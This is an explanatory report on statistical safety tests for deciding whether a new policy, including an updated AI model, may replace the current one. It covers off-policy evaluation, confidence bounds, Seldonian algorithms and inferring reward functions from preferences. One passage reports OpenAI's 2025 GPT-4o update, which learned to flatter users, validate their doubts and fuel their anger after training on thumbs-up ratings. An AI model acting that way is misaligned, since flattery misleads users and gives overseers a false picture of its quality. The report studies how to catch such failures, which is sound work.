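# Safety tests for replacing a policy when both its value and the true reward function are uncertain

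## The decision to replace a policy and its two unknowns

A safety test for policy replacement is a statistical rule for deciding whether a new policy, or way of making decisions, may replace the current one. Such tests are needed in medicine, marketing, inventory control and finance, and more recently wherever a company updates an AI assistant. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) describes the usual situation, in which an organisation has a batch of data that its current policy produced. Many algorithms can use the data to produce a new policy, but a manager will not normally deploy it without some assurance about how it compares with the old one. A safety test provides that assurance by keeping the probability that the change makes things worse within a limit set in advance.

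The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system chooses actions and receives scores for the results. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that chooses an action or response in each situation. A calculator that computes how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal is a policy. A language model, which takes a prompt and returns text, is also a policy, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) treats it as one.

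A *reward function* assigns a number to what happens when a policy acts, and the *value* of a policy is the expected total reward from following it under a given reward function. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) defines value in terms of trajectories. A trajectory is the record of one episode, with its situations, actions and rewards in order. Its return is the sum of those rewards, optionally with less weight on later ones, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy's value is the average return over all the trajectories it might generate. Nobody observes that average directly, so people estimate it from the trajectories they have observed.

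V(π, r) denotes the value of policy π under reward function r. A policy has a value only relative to a reward function, so changing r can change the value even if the policy behaves exactly as before.

The policy now in use is the *incumbent policy*, π₀ (papers also say baseline, initial or reference policy), and the proposed replacement is the *candidate policy*, π₁. What matters for the decision is the *value difference*, the candidate's value minus the incumbent's under the same reward function:

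Δ(r) = V(π₁, r) − V(π₀, r)

The *true reward function*, R, scores outcomes as the people concerned would want them scored. No one has it written down. For a safety test, the candidate is worse than the incumbent when Δ(R) is below zero.

### The guarantee

Let D be the data and A the whole procedure, including any search that produced the candidate. Then A(D) is the policy that comes out at the end, either the candidate or the incumbent. The procedure is safe if

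Pr( V(A(D), R) < V(π₀, R) ) ≤ δ

The probability that the procedure returns a policy worse than the incumbent under the true reward function must be at most δ. Accepting a worse candidate is a *false pass*, and δ is the *error budget*, which the user chooses, often as 0.05. Brunskill (2019), in *Lecture 15* of a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, presents the same condition as the property that a safe algorithm should have, and adds that it must hold no matter how anyone tunes the algorithm's settings.

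*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general condition, Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where a is the algorithm and g measures the behaviour the user wants to limit. Setting g to the incumbent's value minus the returned policy's value recovers the condition above. Methods that meet that condition for a known reward function are called high-confidence policy improvement methods. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) proposes an algorithm, POSTPI, for when the user has only preference data and R is unknown.

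The only random quantity in the formula is D. R is unknown but fixed, and once the data are in, the candidate they produced either is or is not worse than the incumbent. δ limits how often the procedure would pass a worse candidate over many repetitions, each with a fresh dataset from the same source. With δ = 0.05, at most one repetition in twenty would end in a false pass. This does not mean that a candidate that has just passed is 95% likely to be an improvement. If a team tests a hundred candidates that are all worse than the incumbent, the guarantee allows an average of five to pass, all of them falsely. How far to trust a particular pass therefore depends partly on how good the proposed candidates tend to be, which δ does not measure. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh make the related point that calling a policy safe describes our belief given the observed data, not a property of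 the policy.

The error probability δ also covers only a single test. A company that tests one new candidate a month at δ = 0.05 can be sure only that the probability of at least one false pass in the year is at most 12 × 0.05 = 0.60. The 2015 paper gave a bound of 2δ for any number of runs. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected it to kδ for k runs, capped at 1, and noted that the actual probability may be lower.

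A safety test must allow a small probability of error if it is ever to permit a change. The University of Massachusetts' *AI Safety* page, a plain-language account of the 2019 work, explains that an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act.

The procedure can also *refuse*, which means keeping the incumbent whether or not the candidate is better. Refusal is always available because it can never be a false pass. If the procedure returns π₀, the difference in value is V(π₀, R) − V(π₀, R), which is zero for every R. Petrik and colleagues rely on the same fact when they search for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement, which cannot be negative because the baseline scores zero. In the 2019 paper, a procedure that refuses returns "no solution found". One common cause is too little data for the δ the user has requested.

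The guarantee limits false passes, in which a worse candidate replaces the incumbent, but not the opposite mistake of keeping the incumbent when the candidate is better. A procedure that rejected every candidate would therefore satisfy the guarantee but be useless. The guarantee is also relative to the incumbent, so a test that keeps the incumbent in place has worked as designed even if the incumbent does a good deal of harm.

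### What reduces each uncertainty

Finding Δ(R) requires knowing how the two policies behave and how to score their behaviour. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, note both that the data come in a limited batch and that it is hard to define a reward function that reflects what people implicitly know about reasonable behaviour.

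*Estimation uncertainty* is uncertainty about a policy's value, for a given reward function, that comes from having limited data. More behavioural data reduce it, and four times as many independent observations halve the typical error. This holds only while the future resembles the past. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh warn that their guarantees become approximate where the environment drifts, and cite online advertising, where companies retrain every day for that reason.

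*Reward uncertainty* is uncertainty about which reward function is the true one. Evidence about what people want reduces it, but a million more logged conversations would not if they recorded only what the assistant did. In the usual method for language models, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The underlying statistical model assumes that each response has a hidden reward, and that people are more likely to pick the response with the higher reward as the gap between the two grows. Developers then fit a reward model, a function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, and use it in place of the hidden reward function.

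Much of the work on safe replacement takes the reward function as given. Petrik and colleagues assume that the true reward is known and that only the environment's dynamics are uncertain. They remark that extending the method to estimated rewards is straightforward and omit the extension for brevity. Their remark seems fair when a sales ledger or a glucose monitor records the reward with some noise, since more readings will average the noise away. This reasoning doesn't apply to a reward that nobody records, because there are no readings to average.

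A replacement at OpenAI shows that a policy can do well on the measured reward and poorly on the true one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The company finished the rollout on 25 April 2025 and began a full return to the previous version on 28 April. Before launch, the offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small share of users who received the new version in a live trial (an A/B test) had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response. The new version turned out to flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger.

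The failure was partly a lack of behavioural evidence, since no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and partly a problem with the scoring. The training had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the primary signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test relied on similar ratings and preferences, so a test ten times as large would have estimated more precisely how much users liked the update, without showing whether their approval was the right thing to measure.

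### An invented example

In an example with invented figures, an assistant handles customer requests. The incumbent policy resolves 50% of requests and makes a harmful error in 10%, while the candidate resolves 60% and makes a harmful error in 14%. The reward is 1 for each resolved request minus λ (lambda) for each harmful error, so λ is the number of resolved requests needed to offset one harmful error. Its value is unknown, and it is the only source of uncertainty about the reward in this example.

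Counting value per request, the incumbent is worth 0.50 − 0.10λ and the candidate 0.60 − 0.14λ. Subtracting gives the value difference:

Δ(λ) = 0.10 − 0.04λ

It reaches zero when λ = 0.10 / 0.04 = 2.5. In a thousand requests, the candidate resolves 100 more than the incumbent and makes 40 more harmful errors, or 2.5 extra resolutions for each extra error. Someone who thinks one extra harmful error outweighs 2.5 extra resolutions should keep the incumbent.

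| λ | Incumbent's value | Candidate's value | Value difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.32 | +0.02 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| 9 | −0.40 | −0.66 | −0.26 |

When λ exceeds 5, the incumbent's value is negative and its users would be better off with no assistant, but comparing the two policies does not reveal this.

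The percentages are estimates from a trial. The difference in resolution rates is +0.10 with a standard error of 0.02, and the difference in harmful-error rates is +0.04 with a standard error of 0.01. (A standard error is the typical difference between an estimate and the true value due to chance.) The example treats the two estimates as independent, as they would be if testers had measured resolutions and harmful errors on separate samples of requests. Standard errors of these sizes would require roughly 1,200 requests per policy for the resolution rates and 2,100 per policy for the harmful-error rates.

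Four times as many requests would reduce the standard errors to 0.01 and 0.005 but would not reduce the uncertainty about λ. A survey that fixed λ at exactly 2 would not improve either estimate. Both uncertainties affect the comparison of λ with the break-even point, because 2.5 is a ratio of two estimates. If the true differences were 0.08 and 0.05, each one standard error worse for the candidate than estimated, the break-even point would fall to 1.6. If they were 0.12 and 0.03, each one standard error better, it would rise to 4.

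Rewards of this form are in use, with very different penalties. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes instructing language models, in each test question, to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold t, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. This penalty corresponds to λ. It is 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9, and the invented candidate breaks even at a threshold of about 0.71. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. That error would reverse the decision here, since the candidate is better at a penalty of 2 and worse at 3. One prompt in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) deducts 100 points for a wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

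The choice of penalty changes real rankings too. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 6,000 factual questions and set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1. GPT-5, in its high-effort setting, tied for the most correct answers, at 39%, but gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining questions. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly, made far fewer errors and came first on the penalised score. On these rounded figures, GPT-5 would rank above Claude only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about a sixth of the reward for a correct one.

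Benchmark designers can choose a penalty for errors and announce it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends doing so even if the number is somewhat arbitrary, because the ideal penalty would reflect real harms, which vary with the problem, the application and the users. A company deciding whether to release the candidate cannot simply choose a number, because it has to learn from evidence how much the additional errors would harm its users.

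## Testing a candidate when the reward is known

Suppose the company in the invented example has settled what a harmful error costs. One error offsets one resolved request, so λ = 1, and only estimation uncertainty remains. The estimated value difference is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. Because the two estimates are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.02² + 0.01²) = √0.0005 ≈ 0.0224

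A *lower confidence bound* is a number, computed from data, that lies at or below the quantity of interest with at least a stated probability. When the errors are roughly normal, subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the estimate gives a one-sided 95% bound. Here the bound is 0.06 − 1.645 × 0.0224 ≈ 0.023. The safety test accepts a candidate whose bound is above zero, so this one passes.

If a candidate is worse than the incumbent, the true difference is below zero, and the test passes the candidate only if the bound is above the true difference. That happens at most 5% of the time, which is within the error budget. With a standard error of this size, a candidate with a true advantage of 0.06 would pass in about 85% of trials, and one with a true advantage of 0.02 in only about 23%.

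The trial behind these figures ran the candidate on real requests. When a bad policy could injure a patient or lose a lot of money, people want some evidence before they run it at all. *Off-policy evaluation* can provide this evidence by estimating a policy's value from data that a different policy produced.

### Reusing the incumbent's logs

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to compute a lower bound on the value of a policy that nobody has run. Their method starts from logged trajectories, each with its return (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1) and the probability with which the incumbent chose each action. Every trajectory τ then gets an *importance weight*, the probability of its actions under the candidate divided by their probability under the incumbent:

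w(τ) = [π₁(a₁|s₁) / π₀(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π₁(a_T|s_T) / π₀(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that policy π takes action a in situation s, and T is the number of steps. A trajectory's *weighted return* is its return times its weight, and the average weighted return estimates the candidate's value.

Suppose the incumbent offers a refund to 20% of dissatisfied customers and the candidate would offer one to 40%. Each logged refund counts twice, because the candidate would produce twice as many. Each logged refusal counts 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 times. The average weight is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the reweighting changes the mix of cases but not their total.

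The estimate is correct on average. If P₀(τ) and P₁(τ) are the probabilities of a trajectory under the incumbent and the candidate, and G(τ) is its return, then

Σ P₀(τ) × G(τ) × P₁(τ)/P₀(τ) = Σ P₁(τ) × G(τ) = V(π₁)

The probability of a trajectory also depends on how customers react, but that factor is the same under both policies and cancels in the ratio. The method therefore needs only the two policies' action probabilities, not a model of the customers.

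Importance weighting makes the estimate noisy, and the noise grows quickly with the number of steps because the ratios multiply. A ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps gives a weight of about a million. Thomas and colleagues illustrated this with the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 100,000 trajectories of 20 steps, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, while the largest possible was over a billion. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) still lists this "curse of horizon" as a reason that bounds from importance weights are often too low to be useful.

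Reweighting also cannot provide evidence about actions the incumbent never takes. The two policies need *overlap*, meaning that the incumbent must at least sometimes do whatever the candidate would do. Without it, the average leaves out part of the candidate's behaviour, which amounts to scoring that part as zero. Returns run from 0 to 1, so this can only understate the candidate's value. Thomas and colleagues prove that their lower bound still holds in this case, so poor overlap leads to refusals rather than false passes.

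This protection depends on the rescaling. At λ = 1, a request in the invented example can score anything from −1 to 1. If an analyst weighted the raw scores, an untried action that always caused a harmful error would score 0 instead of −1, and the candidate would look better than it is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore tells users to shift and rescale negative returns before applying the bound, then convert the result back.

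More logs from the incumbent do not help evaluate an action it never takes. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises checking overlap before trying to improve the policy, and holding off deployment where overlap is poor. A less drastic option is to change the policy only where data are plentiful. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SPIBB, an algorithm that copies the incumbent for every situation-action pair that appears in the data fewer than a set number of times. SPIBB's guarantee includes a margin, so the new policy may be slightly worse than the incumbent.

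*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adds synthetic trajectories for the candidate and uses the real ones to correct the generator's bias. Its intervals covered the true values in tests on inventory, robotics and sepsis simulators, and the researchers also applied the method to hospital records. But the correction reweights the real trajectories, so the method still needs some overlap between the candidate and the policy that collected the data.

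### From weighted returns to a lower bound

An average of 0.191 is only an estimate, and a safety test needs a bound. *Concentration inequalities* limit how far an average is likely to fall from its true mean, at any sample size and without assuming a normal distribution. The best known is Hoeffding's. If n independent values lie between 0 and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ

true mean ≥ average − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

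Because b is over a billion, the bound is useless. Thomas and colleagues compared it with three alternatives on the same 100,000 mountain-car trajectories. All four bounds are valid at any sample size.

| Inequality | 95% lower bound | What loosens it |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | The largest possible value, divided by √n |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 | The largest possible value, divided by n, and the observed variance |
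| Anderson | 0.055 | The largest observed value |
| Thomas and colleagues | 0.154 | A cap chosen by the user, and the variance below it |

Their own inequality replaces every weighted return X above a cap c with c itself. Lowering the largest values can only lower the mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the original. Writing Y for the capped values, Ȳ for their average and s² for their sample variance, the bound with a single cap is

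V(π₁) ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n)

The cap has to be low enough to keep the middle term small but high enough to avoid reducing the average too much. In the mountain-car data, the best cap was around 100. The user has to choose the cap without looking at the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues chose it using one-twentieth of the trajectories and computed the bound from the rest.

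Bounds of this type are loose in small samples, even when returns have a modest range. For returns between 0 and 1, 100 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the middle term alone lowers the bound by 0.087, however consistent the returns are. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) had this problem when bounding the average cost of a policy from 100 test episodes.

Approximate bounds are tighter. Student's t-test subtracts a multiple of the standard error, as in the calculation at the start of this section, and assumes that the average is nearly normally distributed. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed values and uses the spread of their averages. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues compared both with the capped inequality on samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a distribution with a long upper tail, running 100,000 trials with an allowed error rate of 5%. The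 inequality's bound was never wrong, so it was far more conservative than necessary. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. Neither approximation carries a guarantee, and on other distributions the error rate of either could exceed δ. The paper calls an algorithm "safe" if it uses the exact inequality and "semi-safe" if it uses an approximation.

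The choice of bound can change whether a candidate passes. In the invented trial at λ = 1, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts about 0.062 from the estimate of 0.06, so the lower bound is −0.002 and the candidate fails. It would pass with about 8% more requests and the same results.

Off-policy tests need much more data than live trials, as a test on advertising shows. Thomas and colleagues used a large company's website data to build a simulator in which a policy chooses between two classes of advertisement over 20 steps. The incumbent earned about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the candidate about 0.086. The candidate's 95% lower bound reached 0.077, just above the incumbent's value, only after 2 million of the incumbent's trajectories. A live trial with 10,000 trajectories from each policy would pass this candidate about three times in four, by a rough calculation that treats clicks as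 independent and uses an approximate bound. A site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day may be willing to collect 2 million trajectories to avoid exposing anyone to an untested policy, but a hospital would rarely have that many.

### High-confidence policy improvement

So far the tester has been given a single candidate. Usually an algorithm searches for one among thousands of policies, and the guarantee fails if it searches and tests on the same data. Thomas and colleagues give the simplest case, in which a procedure tests two bad policies on the same data and returns either one that passes. The procedure has two chances to err, so its error rate can reach 2δ. A search over thousands of policies will almost certainly find one that does well on that dataset by chance.

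Their remedy, *high-confidence policy improvement*, is the origin of the safety tests in this report. It works in four steps:

1. Split the trajectories at random, with one-fifth for the search and four-fifths for the test.
2. Use the search data to find one candidate that looks good and seems likely to pass.
3. Compute the candidate's lower bound from the test data alone.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches a required level, and otherwise keep the incumbent.

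The guarantee holds however greedy or badly tuned the search is, because the test data play no part in choosing the candidate. A poor search only makes refusals more common. When data are scarce, the search tends to produce candidates that look excellent and then fail the test, so the paper also includes a version that keeps candidates close to the incumbent.

Thomas and colleagues tried the method on a small grid maze, the mountain car and an advertising simulator, with δ = 0.05 and the required level set to an estimate of the incumbent's value. On the mountain car, the exact inequality never allowed a change with 50 trajectories but did with 900, or with 400 when the search stayed close to the incumbent. All three kinds of bound led to an optimal policy with 5,000 trajectories, and the bootstrap needed the least data.

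False passes were less common than permitted. There were none in the maze or the advertising problem, and the rate was below 0.6% on the mountain car. The advertising result is weak evidence because its curves average only ten runs. A procedure that gave false passes in a quarter of runs would still give none in ten runs about 6% of the time.

The split matters just as much in newer work that trains directly on the lower bound. *Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) controls buses that may leave their route to pick up passengers. It trains a neural network to predict the 2015 bound from a policy's parameters, then adjusts the policy to raise the prediction. The paper reports better average and worst-case results than rival methods, and includes a test in a simulation of a Chicago route. But a bound used as a training target no longer holds with its stated confidence, because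 training favours policies that did well in the data by chance. A final test on trajectories not used in training is needed to restore that confidence.

### Repeated rounds

An organisation that improves its policy once will probably want to do so again. In each round, the 2015 paper's incremental algorithm, Daedalus, collects new trajectories, searches for candidates, tests them, and adds any that pass to a list of policies it may run. Its total error probability over k rounds is at most kδ, as corrected in Thomas's erratum.

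This limit follows from Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. It holds whether or not the rounds are independent. If they were independent, the limit would be 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, which for twelve rounds at 0.05 is 0.46 instead of 0.60. Daedalus reuses its search data from round to round, and Thomas leaves open whether the lower figure applies.

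A company can keep the yearly total at 0.05 by giving each of twelve monthly tests a budget of 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042. Each test then subtracts 2.64 standard errors instead of 1.645. In the invented example, the bound falls from 0.023 to 0.001, and the candidate barely passes. A candidate with an estimated difference of 0.058 would have failed.

Using fresh test data in every round requires a lot of data, and the published incremental results come from a variant, Daedalus2, that keeps its old test data after a successful change. Those data have already influenced which policy runs next and therefore which candidates appear later, so the proof covers the variant only up to its first change of policy. Thomas and colleagues argue that this effect is small compared with the caution of the exact inequality. That seems plausible, but the t-test and the bootstrap leave less room for error. The variant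 did learn faster, because each improved policy gathered data about better behaviour. With 200 mountain-car trajectories and an approximate bound, it reached average returns between 0.7 and 0.86, against about 0.6 for a single round.

### Several candidates in one test

Choosing a single candidate using a fifth of the data is risky, because a slightly different sample might have led to a different choice. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) can test several candidates together. It studies threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff, so each candidate is a different cutoff. Its test bounds the value difference, whereas the 2015 method compares the candidate with a fixed number.

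When any one of several candidates can be adopted if it passes, each needs a stricter test, though less so the more similar they are. Five candidates with independent estimates each need a margin of about 2.32 standard errors to keep the total error at 5%, while five identical ones need only the usual 1.645. Neighbouring cutoffs treat nearly the same people, so their estimates are correlated. CSPI-MT estimates these correlations, simulates how large the joint errors could be, and sets the margin to match. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass and adds others with larger estimated gains as long as all of them still look likely to pass.

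Cho and colleagues compared their methods with high-confidence policy improvement on artificial data and on a French experiment comparing public with private job counselling among 33,797 unemployed people. At a 5% error limit, their methods passed a better policy more than twice as often as the 2015 t-test on two artificial problems, and about 50% more often on the French data. The exact version of the 2015 method never passed anything, but this comparison is a little unfair because Cho and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality instead of the capped one.

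Another simulation used a case in which the incumbent policy, treating nobody, was the best available. Adopting the cutoff with the largest estimated gain, without a safety test, made things worse more than 80% of the time. The methods that used a safety test all stayed within their error limits. CSPI-MT's guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it holds only as the sample grows without limit, so these simulations are the main evidence that the method also works with realistic amounts of data. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), a related test also kept errors at or below 5% in more than 2,000 simulated repetitions.

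No correction for multiple testing is needed when a candidate has to pass every test. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares robot policies on three tasks, tests each at an error level of 0.01, and reports a total error probability of 0.03 for the claim that the new policy is better on all three. That probability is at most 0.01, because if the claim is false, the new policy is not better on at least one task, and accepting the claim requires an error in that task's test. The same reasoning applies to a candidate that must pass under several reward functions.

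Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply simultaneous tests to language models in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*. They study a method that samples N responses from a model and returns the one an automatic scorer ranks highest. Each N is a candidate policy, and N = 1 is the incumbent. On a set of school mathematics problems, the average score kept rising with N, while the share of correct answers could peak and then fall. Their test therefore uses the observed outcome, such as whether the answer was correct, and computes a lower bound on the improvement over N = 1 for all values of N at once. It selects the N with the highest bound, or keeps N = 1 if no bound is above zero.

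Companies that use a model through a paid interface often cannot see the probabilities that importance weights require. Schweisthal and colleagues instead estimate the weights by sampling more responses and ranking them. Their candidate returns the highest-scoring of N responses from the incumbent model. If a share F of the incumbent's responses to a prompt score below the logged one, the logged response's weight is roughly N × Fᴺ⁻¹. With N = 4, a top response gets a weight of 4 and a middling one 0.5. The weight never exceeds N, and overlap is automatic because every response the candidate returns comes from the incumbent. The guarantee is again asymptotic.

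### The Seldonian framework

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) extended the method from total reward to any behaviour that a user can measure. It named the result the *Seldonian framework*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. In ordinary machine learning, a user who wants to rule out some behaviour adds a penalty to the objective and has to guess its size. In the Seldonian framework, the designer looks for an algorithm that does as well as possible on a chosen objective while respecting one or more separate limits. Each limit has the form given earlier, Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ. The user chooses g and the error budget δ for each limit, and the designer has to make sure that the algorithm respects every limit. For policies, the user supplies a score r′ for outcomes, and g is the incumbent's expected score minus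 the new policy's. The score can be as simple as −1 whenever something undesirable happens and 0 otherwise.

The invented candidate passes at λ = 1, where extra resolutions make up for extra errors. It would clearly fail a separate limit requiring that harmful errors not increase, since its estimated error rate is 4 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 1 point. With such a limit, the company doesn't have to choose λ, but it must reject every candidate that makes a few more errors, even if it also achieves many more resolutions.

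Thomas and colleagues tested the framework on predictions of university grades for 43,303 students. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence. In a diabetes simulator, a standard algorithm often proposed insulin doses that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could find improvements with three to six months of simulated data.

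Later work has kept the same basic design. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) uses it to choose among ready-made policies for an agent with unfamiliar teammates, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies it to language models. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) argues that a Seldonian algorithm can provide safety guarantees for the solutions it returns but cannot regulate a policy trained by someone else. The safety test alone can still accept or reject such a policy, provided the test data were not used to produce it.

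The 2017 paper states that the framework does not deal with undesirable behaviour that the user never thought of. The user also has to be able to score the behaviour they did think of. In the diabetes study, a formula based on blood-sugar readings provided this score.

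## Which reward functions the evidence leaves open

A company that runs an assistant has no harm-scoring formula like the one in the diabetes study. It has to infer the true reward function from what people choose and do, and many functions usually fit that evidence. The *plausible set* contains the reward functions that the evidence has not ruled out at a stated confidence level.

An analyst starts with a class of reward functions that should include the true one, then removes those that conflict with any piece of evidence. In the invented example, the class has one function for each λ ≥ 0, so the plausible set is a range of values of λ.

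Suppose the company asks customers which of two outcomes they prefer. In the first, the assistant resolves a request but makes a harmful error, which scores 1 − λ. In the second, it leaves the request unresolved and makes no error, which scores 0. Customers who always choose the outcome with the higher reward will choose the first only if λ is below 1, so their answer shows only whether λ is below 1. Customers with λ = 1.1 and customers with λ = 50 would both choose the second outcome, and asking more customers would not distinguish these values. If they choose the second outcome, λ could still be on either side of the break-even point of 2.5.

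### From choices to a confidence region

Real people answer less consistently, and how often they pick the worse outcome can provide information about λ. The usual tool is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the hidden-reward model described earlier, with an exact formula for the probability of a choice:

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

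Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) derives the formula by assuming that each person perceives a response's reward plus a random error from a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on one side. The difference between two such errors follows the curve in the formula.

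The *likelihood* of a reward function is the probability it gives to all the choices people actually made. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum over comparisons:

ℓ(r) = Σ log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) ]

Functions whose likelihood comes close to that of the fitted reward model remain plausible, and functions that fall far below it do not.

The calculation is simplest when the reward is linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of known features of a response. Let θ be the list of weights, θ̂ the fitted weights, zᵢ the difference in features between the two responses in comparison i, and pᵢ the fitted probability of choosing the first. In large samples, an approximate confidence region contains every θ that satisfies

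(θ − θ̂)ᵀ J (θ − θ̂) ≤ c, where J = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ

J adds up the information from all the comparisons. Comparing two responses that have the same amount of a feature gives no information about that feature's weight. The constant c depends on the confidence level and the number of weights. With two weights, the region is an ellipse, and c is 5.99 at 95% confidence.

The invented example has one weight for a resolution and another for a harmful error. Suppose the company asks two questions and gets 100 answers to each. The first question offers a resolved and an unresolved request, both without an error, and 88 people choose the resolved one. The weight on a resolution is then a = ln(88/12) ≈ 1.99. When the resolved request comes with a harmful error, 12 people choose it, so the two weights add up to b = ln(12/88) ≈ −1.99. λ is the number of resolutions that one harmful error cancels out,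 so its estimate is 1 − b/a = 2.

The 95% region for a and b is a circle with a radius of 0.75, and the points inside it give λ values from about 1.6 to 2.8. With 400 answers to each question in the same proportions, the radius halves and the range narrows to about 1.8 to 2.3. The break-even point of 2.5 is in the first range but not the second.

Earlier, the answer to the second question showed only whether λ was below 1. Now it helps estimate the value of λ, because the Bradley–Terry model assumes a fixed relationship between the size of a reward gap and the frequency of mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate will be wrong too.

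### What behaviour reveals

People also reveal their preferences in how they work. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers reward functions from demonstrations, which are records of a competent person doing the task. It usually assumes that the demonstrator's policy has the highest possible value under the true reward function.

Suppose the company has no survey but has records of the staff who answer its telephones. At their normal pace, they resolve 70% of requests and make a harmful error in 5%. The company once tried having them rush, which gave 72% and 9%, and having them double-check everything, which gave 64% and 3%. The staff then went back to their normal pace. If that pace is the best of the three under the true reward function, it must be at least as good as rushing:

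0.70 − 0.05λ ≥ 0.72 − 0.09λ, so λ ≥ 0.5

It must also be at least as good as double-checking:

0.70 − 0.05λ ≥ 0.64 − 0.03λ, so λ ≤ 3

The evidence leaves λ between 0.5 and 3, and the rest of the example uses this interval. In practice the percentages would be estimates, so the interval would hold only at some confidence level. The interval includes the break-even point, 2.5, so the records do not show whether the candidate is better than the incumbent. If customers answered without mistakes, asking them to choose between a resolution with an error and neither would split the interval at 1. On the estimated rates, the candidate would be better throughout the lower part, but the upper part would still include 2.5 and leave the comparison unsettled.

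Watching the staff for another ten years would not narrow the interval, because their normal pace is the best choice for every λ in it. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, describe the general pattern for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. They represent the possible reward functions as a solid whose flat faces are set by linear constraints. The solid divides into regions, each with a single best policy. Observing someone's policy can at most identify the region that contains their reward function.

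Some reward functions can explain any behaviour. If every outcome scores zero, every policy is equally good. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, mention another that scores 0 for whatever the expert did and −1 for everything else. We can't learn what the expert was trying to achieve from either one. The example rules them out only because it assumes from the start that a resolution adds 1 to the reward and an error subtracts λ.

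Like the incumbent's logs, demonstrations provide no evidence about actions that nobody tried. The lower limit of 0.5 exists only because the company once tried rushing. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in general, the exact set of compatible reward functions cannot be learned when some actions are missing from the data.

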